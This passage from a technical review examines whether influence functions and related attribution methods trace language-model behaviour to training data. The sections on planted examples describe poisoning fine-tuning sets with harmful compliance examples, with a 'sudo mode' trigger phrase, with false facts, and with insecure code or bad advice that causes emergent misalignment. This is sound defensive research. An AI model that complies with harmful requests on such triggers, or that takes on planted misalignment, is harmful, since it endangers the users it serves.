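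In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the result hardest to reconcile with a local influence score. They took facts about married couples, stated in only one direction, and added statements that are true by definition, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". No training sentence stated a marriage in the reverse order, but the model learned to answer some of the reversed questions.

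The proof concerns a one-layer transformer whose parameters form the product of two matrices. Many such products fit the training data, and gradient descent in this model tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). A two-by-two table illustrates the effect. The columns are the model's inputs, the rows are its possible predictions, and x is the reverse association.

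| | After reading A | After reading B |
|---|---|---|
| **Predict A** | 1 | x |
| **Predict B** | 1 | 1 |

The 1 in the bottom left is the trained fact, and the other two 1s come from the identity statements. The nuclear norm is 2.24 if x is 0 and 2 if x is 1, so the simplest table that fits the data includes the reverse association. Without the identity statements, those two entries can be 0, and the norm is then smallest when x is also 0. The full proof also assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites.

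Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on 100 invented couples. With the forward facts alone, accuracy on reversed questions stayed near 0%. With the added statements it reached about 50%. The result depended heavily on the details:

- The plain statement "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work. The researchers had to write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", and they got the best results when they repeated each forward fact six times.
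- Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers, about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names.
- Changing the weight decay from 0.30 to 0.15 reduced accuracy from 55% to 12%.

The "identity statement" that worked is less neutral than its name implies, because it trains the model to produce "Alice" after a phrase that refers to her husband. Other sentences teach the model that this husband is Bob. This fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the model must practise predicting A, but the model still had to combine two separate statements to connect Bob with Alice.

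A small calculation shows how an influence score could miss this. Leave out the relation words, and let the strength of the prediction "y after x" be the dot product u(y) · v(x) of two vectors that the model learns. Suppose it has already learned the identity statements, with

u(A) = v(A) = (1, 0) and u(B) = v(B) = (0, 1).

The forward fact depends on u(B) · v(A), so strengthening it changes only u(B) and v(A). The reverse answer depends on u(A) · v(B), which stays at zero. The fact's influence score on the reverse query is therefore zero, and the curvature correction does not change it in this example.

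After a small training step of size η on the fact, v(A) becomes (1, η). If the model then trains on "the name of A is A" again, u(A) moves towards v(A) and gains a positive second component, so u(A) · v(B) rises above zero. Neither text has this effect alone. A gradient dot product calculated after the first step would be positive for the identity statement but still zero for the fact.

### Where a local score should hold

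The middle column of the table is an inference from the formula, because the studies of these training methods did not calculate influence scores for their own texts.

| Training | Expected influence score for the reversed question | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated facts in one order, next-token prediction | Near zero beyond familiarity with the name | Near 0% correct |
| Reversed copies or rewritten statements added | Positive for the added texts, near zero for the originals | 70% to 99% correct with the best reversal method |
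| A hidden and predicted from B | Positive, if the score uses the same training objective | 17% to 100% correct |
| Facts that belong to a larger network | Near zero for the one-way statement, possibly positive for related ones | Better than chance |
| Identity statements added | Could be zero for the fact | About 50% correct |
| One shared vector per entity, very long training | Uncertain | Right answer usually ranked first |

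In the first three rows, the score should correctly predict whether the model learns the reverse direction, because a text helps only if it trains the model to predict A from B. This holds only if the score is computed with the model's actual training objective. Someone who scored a model trained by blank infilling as though it had been trained by next-token prediction would wrongly predict failure.

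A local score is most likely to be wrong in the last two rows. In both, the model seems to learn the reverse direction from the combined effect of many texts over a long training run. Ma and colleagues' proof depends on which of many possible solutions gradient descent prefers, and Grosse and colleagues had warned that influence functions do not model this preference. The sensitivity to weight decay also suggests that this preference matters, since weight decay too favours solutions with a small nuclear norm.

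These exceptions probably matter little for the language models Grosse and colleagues studied. Ordinary pretraining data already contains many facts in both orders, and GPT-3 and Llama still failed to reverse new ones after fine-tuning. They matter more for anyone who designs training data to produce a particular generalisation, because texts that each score zero separately may still have an effect when a model trains on them together.

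## Tests that retrain on random subsets of the data

The reversal curse tests a single prediction about word order. Researchers test influence scores more broadly by training new models on many random subsets of the data and checking whether the scores predict how the models' outputs differ. Leaving out half the examples changes a model far more than leaving out one, so the effects are easier to distinguish from random variation between training runs. Researchers can also reuse the same retrained models for any number of queries and for every method they compare.

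The usual measure of success is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) set the task of predicting a model's output from the list of examples it trained on. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) scored these predictions by their rank correlation with the true outputs and named the measure, as *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) describes.

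### How to calculate the score

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, define the LDS for a query by the following procedure:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure its output on the query. Repeat this with different random seeds and take the average.
3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the examples it contains.
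4. Calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the measured outputs.

They used 100 subsets, trained between 5 and 100 models on each, and averaged the LDS over up to 2,000 queries. The influence scores come from a model trained on all the data, so they don't have to be recalculated for each subset.

Suppose a training set contains six sentences, a to f, whose influence scores on a query are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2 nats. We draw five subsets of three sentences and train a model on each.

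| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured log-probability | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, d | 0.8 | 1 | −2.1 | 1 |
| a, c, f | 0.4 | 2 | −2.9 | 3 |
| b, c, e | 0.3 | 3 | −2.6 | 2 |
| a, e, f | 0.2 | 4 | −3.3 | 4 |
| c, d, f | −0.1 | 5 | −3.4 | 5 |

The scores put two neighbouring subsets in the wrong order. For n subsets without ties, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1)),

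which gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Five subsets are too few for a real test. Of the 120 possible orderings, five would give a correlation of at least 0.9, so random guessing would do this well about 4% of the time. With 100 subsets, the correlation between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of only about 0.1.

Like the correlations with the PBRF, the LDS does not test the size of the scores. Multiplying them all by ten would leave the LDS at 0.9. The LDS is also unaffected by any change that all the subsets share. A model trained on half the data usually predicts everything somewhat worse, but this doesn't change the ranking. A linear estimate can therefore rank the subsets well even though each of them is far from the full dataset.

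### A public test on GPT-2

In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) ran this test on GPT-2, a language model with about 125 million parameters, fine-tuned on the Wikipedia articles in the WikiText-2 dataset. They reused 100 subsets, and the losses from retraining on each, that the developers of Kronfluence, a software library for EK-FAC, had released publicly. Each subset keeps half of the training data, which consists of 512-token blocks. Each query is a block of validation text from the same dataset, and the measured output is the total loss on that block. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers resampled the 100 subsets 1,000 times and recalculated the LDS each time.

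The researchers wanted to know how much of a training gradient they could discard. A gradient takes up 162 MB for GPT-2 and 62 GB for a 32-billion-parameter model, so storing one for every training example is impractical. Their method rescales each gradient for curvature and keeps its components along the EK-FAC directions with the largest eigenvalues. It then finds the combinations of those directions that capture most of the training gradients. It stores only a plus or minus sign for each combination and one scale factor for each layer matrix.

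Uncompressed EK-FAC had the highest LDS of the tested methods that can scale to models with billions of parameters. The one-bit method had a higher LDS with 96 KB per example than any competing compression method had with 1,536 KB. At 384 KB, its LDS was close to that of uncompressed K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the corrected eigenvalues. Most of a gradient is therefore unnecessary for ranking random subsets.

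For OLMo 2, a family of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, retraining on many subsets would have taken too much computation. Heo, Rosser and Kim instead measured how well the compressed scores agreed with EK-FAC's rankings. They justified this with the GPT-2 results, in which ranking 28 versions of the scores by LDS gave nearly the same order as ranking them by agreement with EK-FAC's top 20 examples (a rank correlation of 0.95). But most of those versions were compressed forms of similar scores, and a comparison with EK-FAC cannot reveal EK-FAC's own errors. The OLMo results show that compression preserves the scores, but they don't show whether the scores predict the results of retraining at that size.

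### Replacing the Hessian with random sampling

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting a curvature matrix altogether. They make many small random changes to the trained parameters, while a penalty keeps the model near its starting point and the training loss steers it towards parameters that fit the data. At each step they record the loss on every training example and every query. The influence of example i on a query is then

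−Cov(loss on example i, loss on the query),

where the covariance is taken over the sampled parameters. If the parameters that fit the example well also tend to fit the query well, the covariance is positive, and giving the example more weight should lower the query's loss. The classical influence function is the leading term of this quantity when the Hessian is invertible, but the covariance also reflects nonlinear effects.

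In Kreer and colleagues' retraining tests, the Bayesian scores and EK-FAC had the same LDS within the margin of error. EK-FAC was slightly ahead on larger datasets and slightly behind on smaller ones, and both methods beat TRAK and a simple comparison of gradients. The researchers repeated the procedure five times with new seeds, so the tie is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

These retraining tests used only ResNet-9, an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, although the ICLR 2026 version of Kreer and colleagues' paper presents the method as one for networks with billions of parameters. For the Pythia language models, Kreer and colleagues compared only computing requirements and example results. The method could be useful for questions about word order because it can include every parameter of a language model, even those in the attention layers that Grosse and colleagues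 left out.

### Pretraining from scratch

Most LDS tests of language models use fine-tuning, because each subset requires at least one training run. In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) tested pretraining instead, using a 50-million-parameter model and a pool of 10 billion tokens of web text. They retrained the model on subsets of the pool and measured its loss on five sets of test questions about science, common sense and logic.

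The table shows the rank correlation between the predicted and measured orders of the subsets. TracIn compares gradients at several points in training and adds up the results. TRAK approximates an influence function using randomly compressed gradients. GRASP, the researchers' own method, combines a relevance score for each example with a penalty for subsets whose examples resemble one another.

| Test questions | BM25 | TracIn | TRAK | GRASP |
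|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | 0.062 | 0.114 | 0.059 | 0.312 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.029 | 0.220 | 0.167 | 0.457 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.064 | 0.151 | 0.182 | 0.350 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.089 | 0.163 | −0.062 | 0.260 |
| SciQ | 0.187 | 0.223 | 0.242 | 0.424 |
| Average | 0.051 | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.361 |

The SciQ test used 50 subsets. With that many, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the small differences between TracIn and TRAK could easily be chance. GRASP's lead is more secure. When Min and colleagues retrained on 30 of the subsets with three seeds, GRASP's correlation averaged 0.414, compared with 0.235 for TRAK.

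GRASP had an advantage, however, because the researchers used retraining results from development tasks to choose the weights of its components. A standard influence function uses no retraining results. The advantage partly carried over to tasks not used to choose the weights. With weights chosen on SciQ alone, GRASP scored 0.298 on logical reasoning and 0.309 on OpenBookQA, still above TracIn and TRAK.

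The comparison did not include EK-FAC, the method Grosse and colleagues used, so we cannot infer from the low scores of TracIn and TRAK how it would have done. The results do show that predicting the outcome of pretraining is difficult even when the model is small, and that counting shared words with BM25 hardly helps.

### Following the whole training run

An influence function estimates a training example's effect using only the finished model, but the example affects the model at the moment the model trains on it. The estimate and the actual effect can have opposite signs.

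Suppose a model has one parameter θ, a loss of (θ − x)²/2 and a step size of 0.5, so each step moves θ halfway towards the training number x. θ starts at 0, and we train once on 4 and then once on 8, which moves it to 2 and then to 5. If we skip the 4, θ moves from 0 to 4, so leaving out this example lowers the final value by 1.

In the finished model, θ is 5, so the 4 appears to pull it down. With a curvature of 1 and two training examples, the influence formula therefore predicts that removing the 4 would raise θ by 0.5. This prediction has the wrong sign, because the 4 pulled θ up when the model trained on it. It appears to pull θ down only because later training moved θ above 4.

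Differentiating through the training steps, which researchers call unrolling, gives the right answer. If the 4 has weight 1 + ε, the first step ends at 2 + 2ε. The second step halves the extra 2ε, so training ends at 5 + ε. Setting ε to −1 removes the example and predicts that the final value falls by exactly 1.

Exact unrolling uses a lot of computing resources because it needs the model's state at every training step. Bae, Lin and colleagues proposed an approximation called SOURCE. It divides training into a few segments and treats the statistics of the gradients and curvature as roughly constant within each one. It then applies a formula similar to an influence function to each segment and carries the effects forward to the end of training. In their experiments, SOURCE needed only six saved checkpoints. It can account for the learning rate, the optimiser and when in training the model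 saw an example. For a model trained to convergence on a single objective, it gives approximately the same answer as an ordinary influence function.

Bae, Lin and colleagues tested SOURCE on regression, image classification, text classification and language modelling. It predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods, especially for models that had not converged or had trained in several stages. Both are usually true of large language models, which developers pretrain and then fine-tune.

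### MAGIC and the exact derivative

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the derivative through the whole training run exactly. Let each training example i have a weight wᵢ, which is 1 in the original run and 0 if we leave the example out, and let f(w) be the query's loss after training with these weights. MAGIC predicts

f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1) · ∂f/∂wᵢ,

with the derivatives taken at the original weights.

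The method finds the derivatives by working backwards from the last training step. At each step, it calculates how a small change in the model's state would affect the final loss, and how much each example in the current batch changed that state. The product of the two is the example's contribution at that step, and the sum of its contributions over all steps is ∂f/∂wᵢ. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that the derivatives do not depend on which examples we later remove, so one calculation yields predictions for every possible subset.

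Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random parts of the data and retraining with the same starting parameters and data order. For Gemma-2B, Google's 2-billion-parameter language model, they used three instruction-tuning datasets and measured the loss on questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than random guessing. For ResNet-9, the LDS was 0.96 for MAGIC and about 0.25 for existing methods. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, with 50 test passages as queries, MAGIC's LDS was also close to 1 when they removed a small enough part of the data.

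MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes accurately. The EK-FAC and TRAK predictions had the wrong order of magnitude, and the researchers had to rescale them to fit them on the same plot. An EK-FAC influence score in nats may therefore be useful for ranking but far from the actual change in log-probability after retraining.

The kind of test partly explains the large gap between MAGIC and EK-FAC. Retraining with a fixed seed measures how one particular run would have changed, including effects that depend on the exact order of the batches. A score calculated at the end of training contains no information about that order. In the GPT-2 test with released subsets, the models trained on half the data, and EK-FAC did better than the alternatives. The LDS values from the two tests are not comparable, because they measure success at different tasks.

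Schioppa and colleagues found that predictions became less accurate as training continued, and argued against comparing influence functions with full retraining. MAGIC's success also qualifies that conclusion. A linear prediction can stay accurate over a whole training run if its derivative takes the run into account and the training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the example weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, so Ilyas and Engstrom often had to adjust them, or to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting model. When they started from a partly trained model, the scores left out the effect of any data the model saw in those first steps.

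Each MAGIC query takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single query on a small model, this is less than EK-FAC takes, because EK-FAC needs a large fixed amount of compute. For a large pretrained model, each query would take as much compute as several pretraining runs. The language-model tests of MAGIC all used fine-tuning.

### When the effects do not add up

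MAGIC's LDS falls as more data is removed, because the effects of individual examples no longer sum to their combined effect. Step 3 of the LDS procedure relies on the same sum, so we need to know when it becomes inaccurate.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, extended the usual formula by one term. Let uᵢ be the inverse Hessian times the gradient of example i, and let u be the sum of the uᵢ over the group. The predicted change in the query loss f after removing the group is

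(1/N) ∇fᵀu + (1/2N²) uᵀH_f u,

where H_f is the matrix of second derivatives of the query loss. The first term is the ordinary sum of influence scores. The second term contains a contribution from every pair of examples. Two near-duplicates move the parameters in the same direction, so their contribution is usually positive, which means that losing both does more harm than the separate scores imply.

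To test the formula, the researchers chose groups of similar examples, removed each group and retrained from scratch. They did this for six combinations of model and dataset, with models ranging from logistic regression to ResNet-9. The ordinary sums had a strong rank correlation with the measured effects for handwritten digits but almost none for the harder combinations. Adding the pair term improved the correlation in every case, by as much as 0.67.

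The effects of removing random groups are easier to predict. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, removed 100 random groups from the training data of each of three small classifiers and found that sums of influence scores ranked the effects accurately. They also calculated R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and falls when the predicted sizes are wrong. The sums had a median R² of 0.891 for logistic regression with 30% of the data removed, and 0.965 for ResNet-9 with 1% removed. When the researchers split each group into two clusters and adjusted the weight of each cluster, these figures rose to 0.945 and 0.975.

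Adding up the scores in a cluster can hide opposing effects. In one cluster of handwritten digits, the two halves had opposite effects on the loss for several digits. A total near zero could therefore mean that none of the examples matter, or that two large effects cancel. The error of the sum tended to be larger when the individual scores within a group varied more. Choi and colleagues compared their predictions with the PBRF, not with retrained models, so their high figures are not direct evidence about retraining.

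For pretraining, Min and colleagues compared GRASP's relevance scores with and without the terms for similarity between examples. Summing the relevance scores alone gave an average rank correlation of 0.086, compared with 0.360 for the full method. Adding only a term that depends on each example separately raised the correlation to 0.187, so some of the gain did not come from interactions. When they shuffled the similarities between pairs of examples, the correlation was 0.237. Knowing which examples resemble each other therefore accounts for much of the improvement, but not all of it.

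They also varied how much of the data each subset kept, using the SciQ questions.

| Share of data kept | Relevance scores added up | Full GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.292 | 0.516 |
| 50% | 0.285 | 0.503 |
| 80% | 0.165 | 0.490 |
| 90% | 0.254 | 0.447 |
| 95% | 0.065 | 0.279 |
| 99% | 0.210 | 0.210 |

When the subsets kept only 20% of the data, adding up the scores gave a ranking worse than chance. When they kept 99%, the interactions no longer made a difference, as expected for such a small change. But the correlation was still only 0.210, so additivity cannot be the only problem. The scores for individual examples may be inaccurate, and the effect of removing 1% of the data may be too small to distinguish from seed noise.

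Redundancy matters most when someone uses influence scores to choose training data. Heo, Yun and colleagues selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples for each of seven tasks and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the selection. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores gave an average result of 57.3, compared with 63.0 for a random selection. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the results were 19.4% and 46.8% respectively. With no other change to the method, penalising examples that resembled those already chosen raised the average for influence-based selection to 66.9 and its GSM8K result to 52.7%.

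### Effects that random subsets rarely reveal

A random subset contains nearly the same mixture of examples as the full dataset. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 training documents are about chemistry. A random half will contain about 500 of them, and between 470 and 530 in 95% of cases. An LDS test on these subsets can show whether the scores predict the effect of slightly more or less chemistry, but it provides no direct evidence about a model trained on no chemistry at all.

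The same applies to individual facts that appear many times. Berglund and colleagues included 30 paraphrases of each fact that they stated in only one order. A random half of the dataset would keep about 15 of them, and the chance of losing all 30 is about one in a billion, so almost every retrained model would still learn the fact. To see how a model behaves without the fact, researchers have to remove all its paraphrases on purpose, as in experiments that filter a whole topic out of a corpus.

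A high LDS is also weak evidence that a method identifies the few most influential texts. If 10,000 examples had independent effects and one was ten times as strong as each of the others, that example would cause only about 1% of the variation between random halves. A method that gave it a score of zero but scored the others correctly would still have a correlation of about 0.995 with the measured outputs. Heo, Rosser and Kim therefore also removed the 50 to 300 highest-scoring blocks and retrained GPT-2 with five seeds. Removing the blocks selected by their one-bit scores raised the loss on the validation text more than removing those selected by competing compression methods.

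The queries are also usually similar to the training data. In the GPT-2 test, both come from Wikipedia articles, and the measured output is the total loss on 512 tokens of ordinary text. A method could do well by identifying which training articles share a subject or style with the query. The MMLU questions for Gemma and the science questions for GRASP differ more from the training text, but they don't isolate a particular generalisation, such as recalling a fact in reverse.

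The LDS would be a poor test of the reversal curse even if the queries were reversed questions. If name-first sentences barely help, as the influence scores imply, the log-probability of the name will hardly depend on which of those sentences a subset contains, apart from the effect of familiarity with the name. The remaining differences between the retrained models will be mostly seed noise, so no method can predict how the models rank. A method that correctly predicts no effect would then receive an LDS near zero, just as a useless method would.

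## Tests with planted examples in fine-tuning data

To test whether influence scores can trace a behaviour to its source, researchers often add examples that should cause it, such as replies that comply with harmful requests, to an otherwise harmless fine-tuning set. After fine-tuning, they use an output that shows the behaviour as the query and check whether the planted examples get the highest scores. The test takes one training run, and the researchers know in advance which examples a method should find.

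Without a second training run, however, the test measures detection rather than influence. A text search could find every planted example by its vocabulary without measuring what the model learned from it. An accurate method could also fail the test. Suppose 20 planted examples all teach the same behaviour and any five are enough to teach it. Removing one changes nothing, so its true leave-one-out effect is zero, just like a harmless example's. To test whether the top-ranked examples caused the behaviour, researchers have to remove them, train again, and compare the result with that of removing the same number of examples at random.

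### When harmful examples are rare

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, ran three tests with planted examples on the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. They calculated influence with LiSSA, with the gradient dot product, and with DataInf, which averages the inverses of many single-example curvature matrices instead of inverting their average. Their baseline was representation similarity, which needs no gradients and compares the model's internal activity at the last token of a training example with that at the last token of the query.

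The first test combined 20 harmful examples with different numbers of harmless ones. Even when mixed with 230 harmless examples, the harmful examples together raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2 complied with from 0.24% to 90.48%. The table shows how often the top-ranked training example was harmful.

| Model and method | 20 harmful, 20 harmless | 20 harmful, 60 harmless | 20 harmful, 230 harmless |
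|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | 25% | 8% |
| Llama-2, gradient dot product | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama-2, LiSSA | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-2, DataInf | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% |
| Llama-2, representation similarity | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| Mistral, gradient dot product | 82.5% | 35.0% | 21.2% |
| Mistral, LiSSA | 82.5% | 35.0% | 21.2% |
| Mistral, DataInf | 92.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% |
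| Mistral, representation similarity | 100% | 98.3% | 96.0% |

Some decline is inevitable, because a random guess also succeeds less often when harmful examples are rare. But two of the Llama-2 results are far below the 8% expected from guessing, so those methods must have consistently ranked a harmless example first. This was probably because a harmless example with a very large gradient ranked first for almost every query.

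Representation similarity looks less effective further down the list. With 230 harmless examples, its top 20 contained 51.3% of the harmful examples for Llama-2 and 16.1% for Mistral. The gradient-based methods found 10% to 14%.

The other two tests gave similar results. In one, a method was correct if its top-ranked example belonged to the same class as the query. For Llama-2, the gradient-based methods were correct 27% to 33% of the time for five emotions and 14% to 39% for ten ways of transforming a sentence, but at least 98% for ten kinds of arithmetic problem. In the other test, the model learned to comply with harmful requests that ended in a trigger phrase such as "sudo mode", and a method was correct if its top-ranked example contained the same trigger as the query. The gradient-based methods' accuracy for Llama-2 fell from about 72% with one trigger to between 26% and 43% with five.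 Representation similarity scored 88.5% for emotions and 100% on all the other Llama-2 tests.

### Three proposed explanations

Li and colleagues partly blame approximation error. They argue that under LoRA most directions have almost no curvature, so the damped inverse (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ and the score becomes a gradient dot product. This would explain why LiSSA and the gradient dot product gave such similar results. But the approximation holds only in directions where the curvature is much smaller than λ. If λ is 0.1 and the curvature is 10, the correct weight is about 0.1, while I/λ gives 10. Training gradients tend to lie in the curved directions, so these errors matter. A simpler explanation for the similar results is that Li and colleagues ran LiSSA for only 10 steps, which is usually far too few.

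They also point to uncertain convergence. The gradient-based scores fluctuated in accuracy during fine-tuning, while representation similarity stayed highly accurate. Li and colleagues allowed up to 50 passes over the mixed data. The model may have learned the harmful examples so thoroughly that their gradients were close to zero, which would explain their low scores.

Their most fundamental objection is that influence functions estimate changes in parameters, which may not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama-2's parameters the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made it comply with harmful requests. Influence scores also depend on the direction of the movement, so this result does not count against them. The directions were very different. The two fine-tuned models ended up 0.18 apart, as far as two movements of 0.13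 at right angles would put them.

### Would EK-FAC have done better?

Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, so their results might reflect weaker approximations. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) included EK-FAC in a similar test in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for methods that trace outputs to training data. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 ordinary ones. In a harder version, they added safe refusals of harmful requests, which resemble the unsafe conversations.

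The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B, averaged over three unsafe datasets. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and below 0.01 for a random one. WildGuard is a language model trained to recognise harmful content.

| Method | Ordinary conversations only | Refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.550 | 0.302 |
| DataInf | 0.552 | 0.304 |
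| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| Representation similarity | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

EK-FAC does slightly better than the gradient dot product, but dividing each gradient by its length, as cosine similarity does, helps more. This supports the idea that long gradients caused much of the poor performance in Li and colleagues' tests. The refusals make the scores hard to defend. Training on a refusal should make a harmful answer less probable, so a method that ranks refusals near the top probably misestimates their effect.

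The choice of layers may matter too. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, point out that Li and colleagues averaged influence over all layers, which lets opposing contributions cancel. They planted wrong labels in standard language-understanding datasets, removed the 30% of examples scored as most harmful to accuracy, and retrained with ten seeds. Middle attention layers gave better estimates than the first layers, and combining the layers' rankings often worked better than averaging their scores.

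### Planted false facts, with retraining

Jiao and colleagues used false facts to test more directly whether planted examples have the largest effects, which these detection results do not establish. They chose 20 pairs of answers, such as Microsoft and Google, and replaced the first with the second in half of the relevant training examples. One example stated that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, came from Canada. Adding 3,000 unrelated facts brought the training set to 5,473 examples. Their queries were held-out questions to which the fine-tuned model consistently gave the planted wrong answer. For instance, a model might say that the Italian confectioner Pietro Ferrero died in Canada.

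The false answer never appears in the original fact, so a search for shared words is less useful than in earlier benchmarks. Jiao and colleagues removed the ten top-ranked examples for each entity, retrained, and asked the same questions again. The table shows how often the retrained models still gave the false answer, so lower is better. LESS is gradient cosine similarity adjusted for the optimiser. DataInf and EK-FAC needed too much memory or computation for the 8-billion-parameter model.

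| Method used to choose the examples | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| Representation similarity | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Gradient dot product | 17.0% | 24.1% | 32.5% |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |
| DataInf | 15.5% | 19.4% | – |
| EK-FAC | 15.5% | 14.8% | – |

The methods that found more of the planted examples did not always reduce false answers more when their choices were removed. For Llama-3.2-1B, representation similarity placed 55.2% of the relevant planted examples in its top 50, compared with 48.5% for EK-FAC, but removing EK-FAC's choices left about half as many false answers as removing those of representation similarity. For Llama-3.1-8B, representation similarity and gradient cosine similarity found nearly the same share, 62.5% and 62.6%, but removing their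 choices cut false answers to 20.2% and 1.0% respectively.

These comparisons need caution because Jiao and colleagues selected only queries to which the original models gave the false answer. A newly trained model would probably lose some of those answers even with the same data, and the table has no row for removing nothing or removing examples at random. The Pythia column also depends on very few questions. The set-up implies about 275 held-out questions, and Pythia gave the planted answer to 9.1% of them, or about 25. The difference between LESS and EK-FAC in that column is less than one question.

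Results may also vary widely between training runs, since the averages cover five rounds of questioning rather than five training runs. In the test with unsafe conversations, Jiao and colleagues also removed the 30 top-ranked examples and retrained. On one set of harmful requests, representation similarity had detected the unsafe examples almost perfectly, but removing the examples it ranked highest raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B fully complied from 60% to 74%. Removing unsafe examples is unlikely to make a model less safe, so random variation between training runs is a more plausible explanation.

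### Scoring a concept instead of a completion

Researchers often want to trace a general trait rather than one answer. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects. A single harmful answer is a poor query for this trait because its gradient also reflects its topic, style and wording.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, changed the query to address this. They represent a trait such as "evil" by a direction v in the model's internal activity at one layer. If a(x) is the activity for a test input x, the query becomes the strength of the trait, v · a(x), instead of the log-probability of a completion. In the notation used for the PBRF, the score is

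−(1/N) ∇(v · a(x))ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θₛ).

The training gradient and the curvature stay the same, but the score is no longer in nats.

This can change the ranking. Suppose, for example, that the parameters have two directions, one for legal vocabulary and one for malice, and ignore curvature. A malicious answer full of legal terms has the query gradient (3, 1). Training on a harmless text about tax law would move the parameters by (2, 0), and training on a conspiracy theory would move them by (0, 3). Their scores are 6 and 3, so the tax text ranks first. If we query only malice, the gradient is (0, 1) and the scores are 0 and 3, so the conspiracy theory ranks first.

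Kowal and colleagues found a similar difference in practice. One query answer recommended violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence scores highlighted groups of training texts about legal terms, tax relief and food, while the concept scores highlighted groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets that were half harmless and half bad, removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, and retrained. On all four, choosing examples by concept score changed the model's "evil" rating more than choosing them by ordinary EK-FAC score. For insecure code, they report a rating of about 1% after training on the full dataset and about 10% after training on an influential subset. A few examples can therefore have much more effect alone than when mixed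 with harmless data.

A simple filter that uses no gradients was sometimes enough. It measures each training text's own activity along v, and took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the concept scores. On a real dataset of assistant conversations, full fine-tuning raised the evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% of conversations that the filter rated safest gave a rating of 0.8 and the same score for following instructions. But the filter sometimes failed completely on data that was very different from the test questions, such as wrong answers to mathematics problems.

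### Differences among bad examples

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice. Because every training example was bad, a method could succeed only by finding differences in the examples' effects, not by separating bad examples from good ones.

They also built the query for each test question from ten sampled answers instead of one. They had another model rate the answers, then weighted each answer's gradient by its rating minus the average for that question. The weights add up to zero, so anything the ten answers have in common, such as their topic or language, cancels out.

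For each filtered dataset, they trained 12 models with different starting parameters and data orders. The model trained on all the advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| 20% with the highest influence scores | About 40% |
| 20% with the lowest influence scores | Almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | Little change |
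| 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | About 47% |

Misalignment also generally rose with the score between these extremes when Paulo and colleagues divided the data into tenths by score and trained on each tenth separately. The misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher after training on the top tenth than on a random tenth, and about 20 points lower after training on the bottom tenth. Part of the difference may come from how well the models learned to give bad advice. Training on the lowest-scoring 20% also reduced bad answers to career questions, from about 95% to just under 80%.

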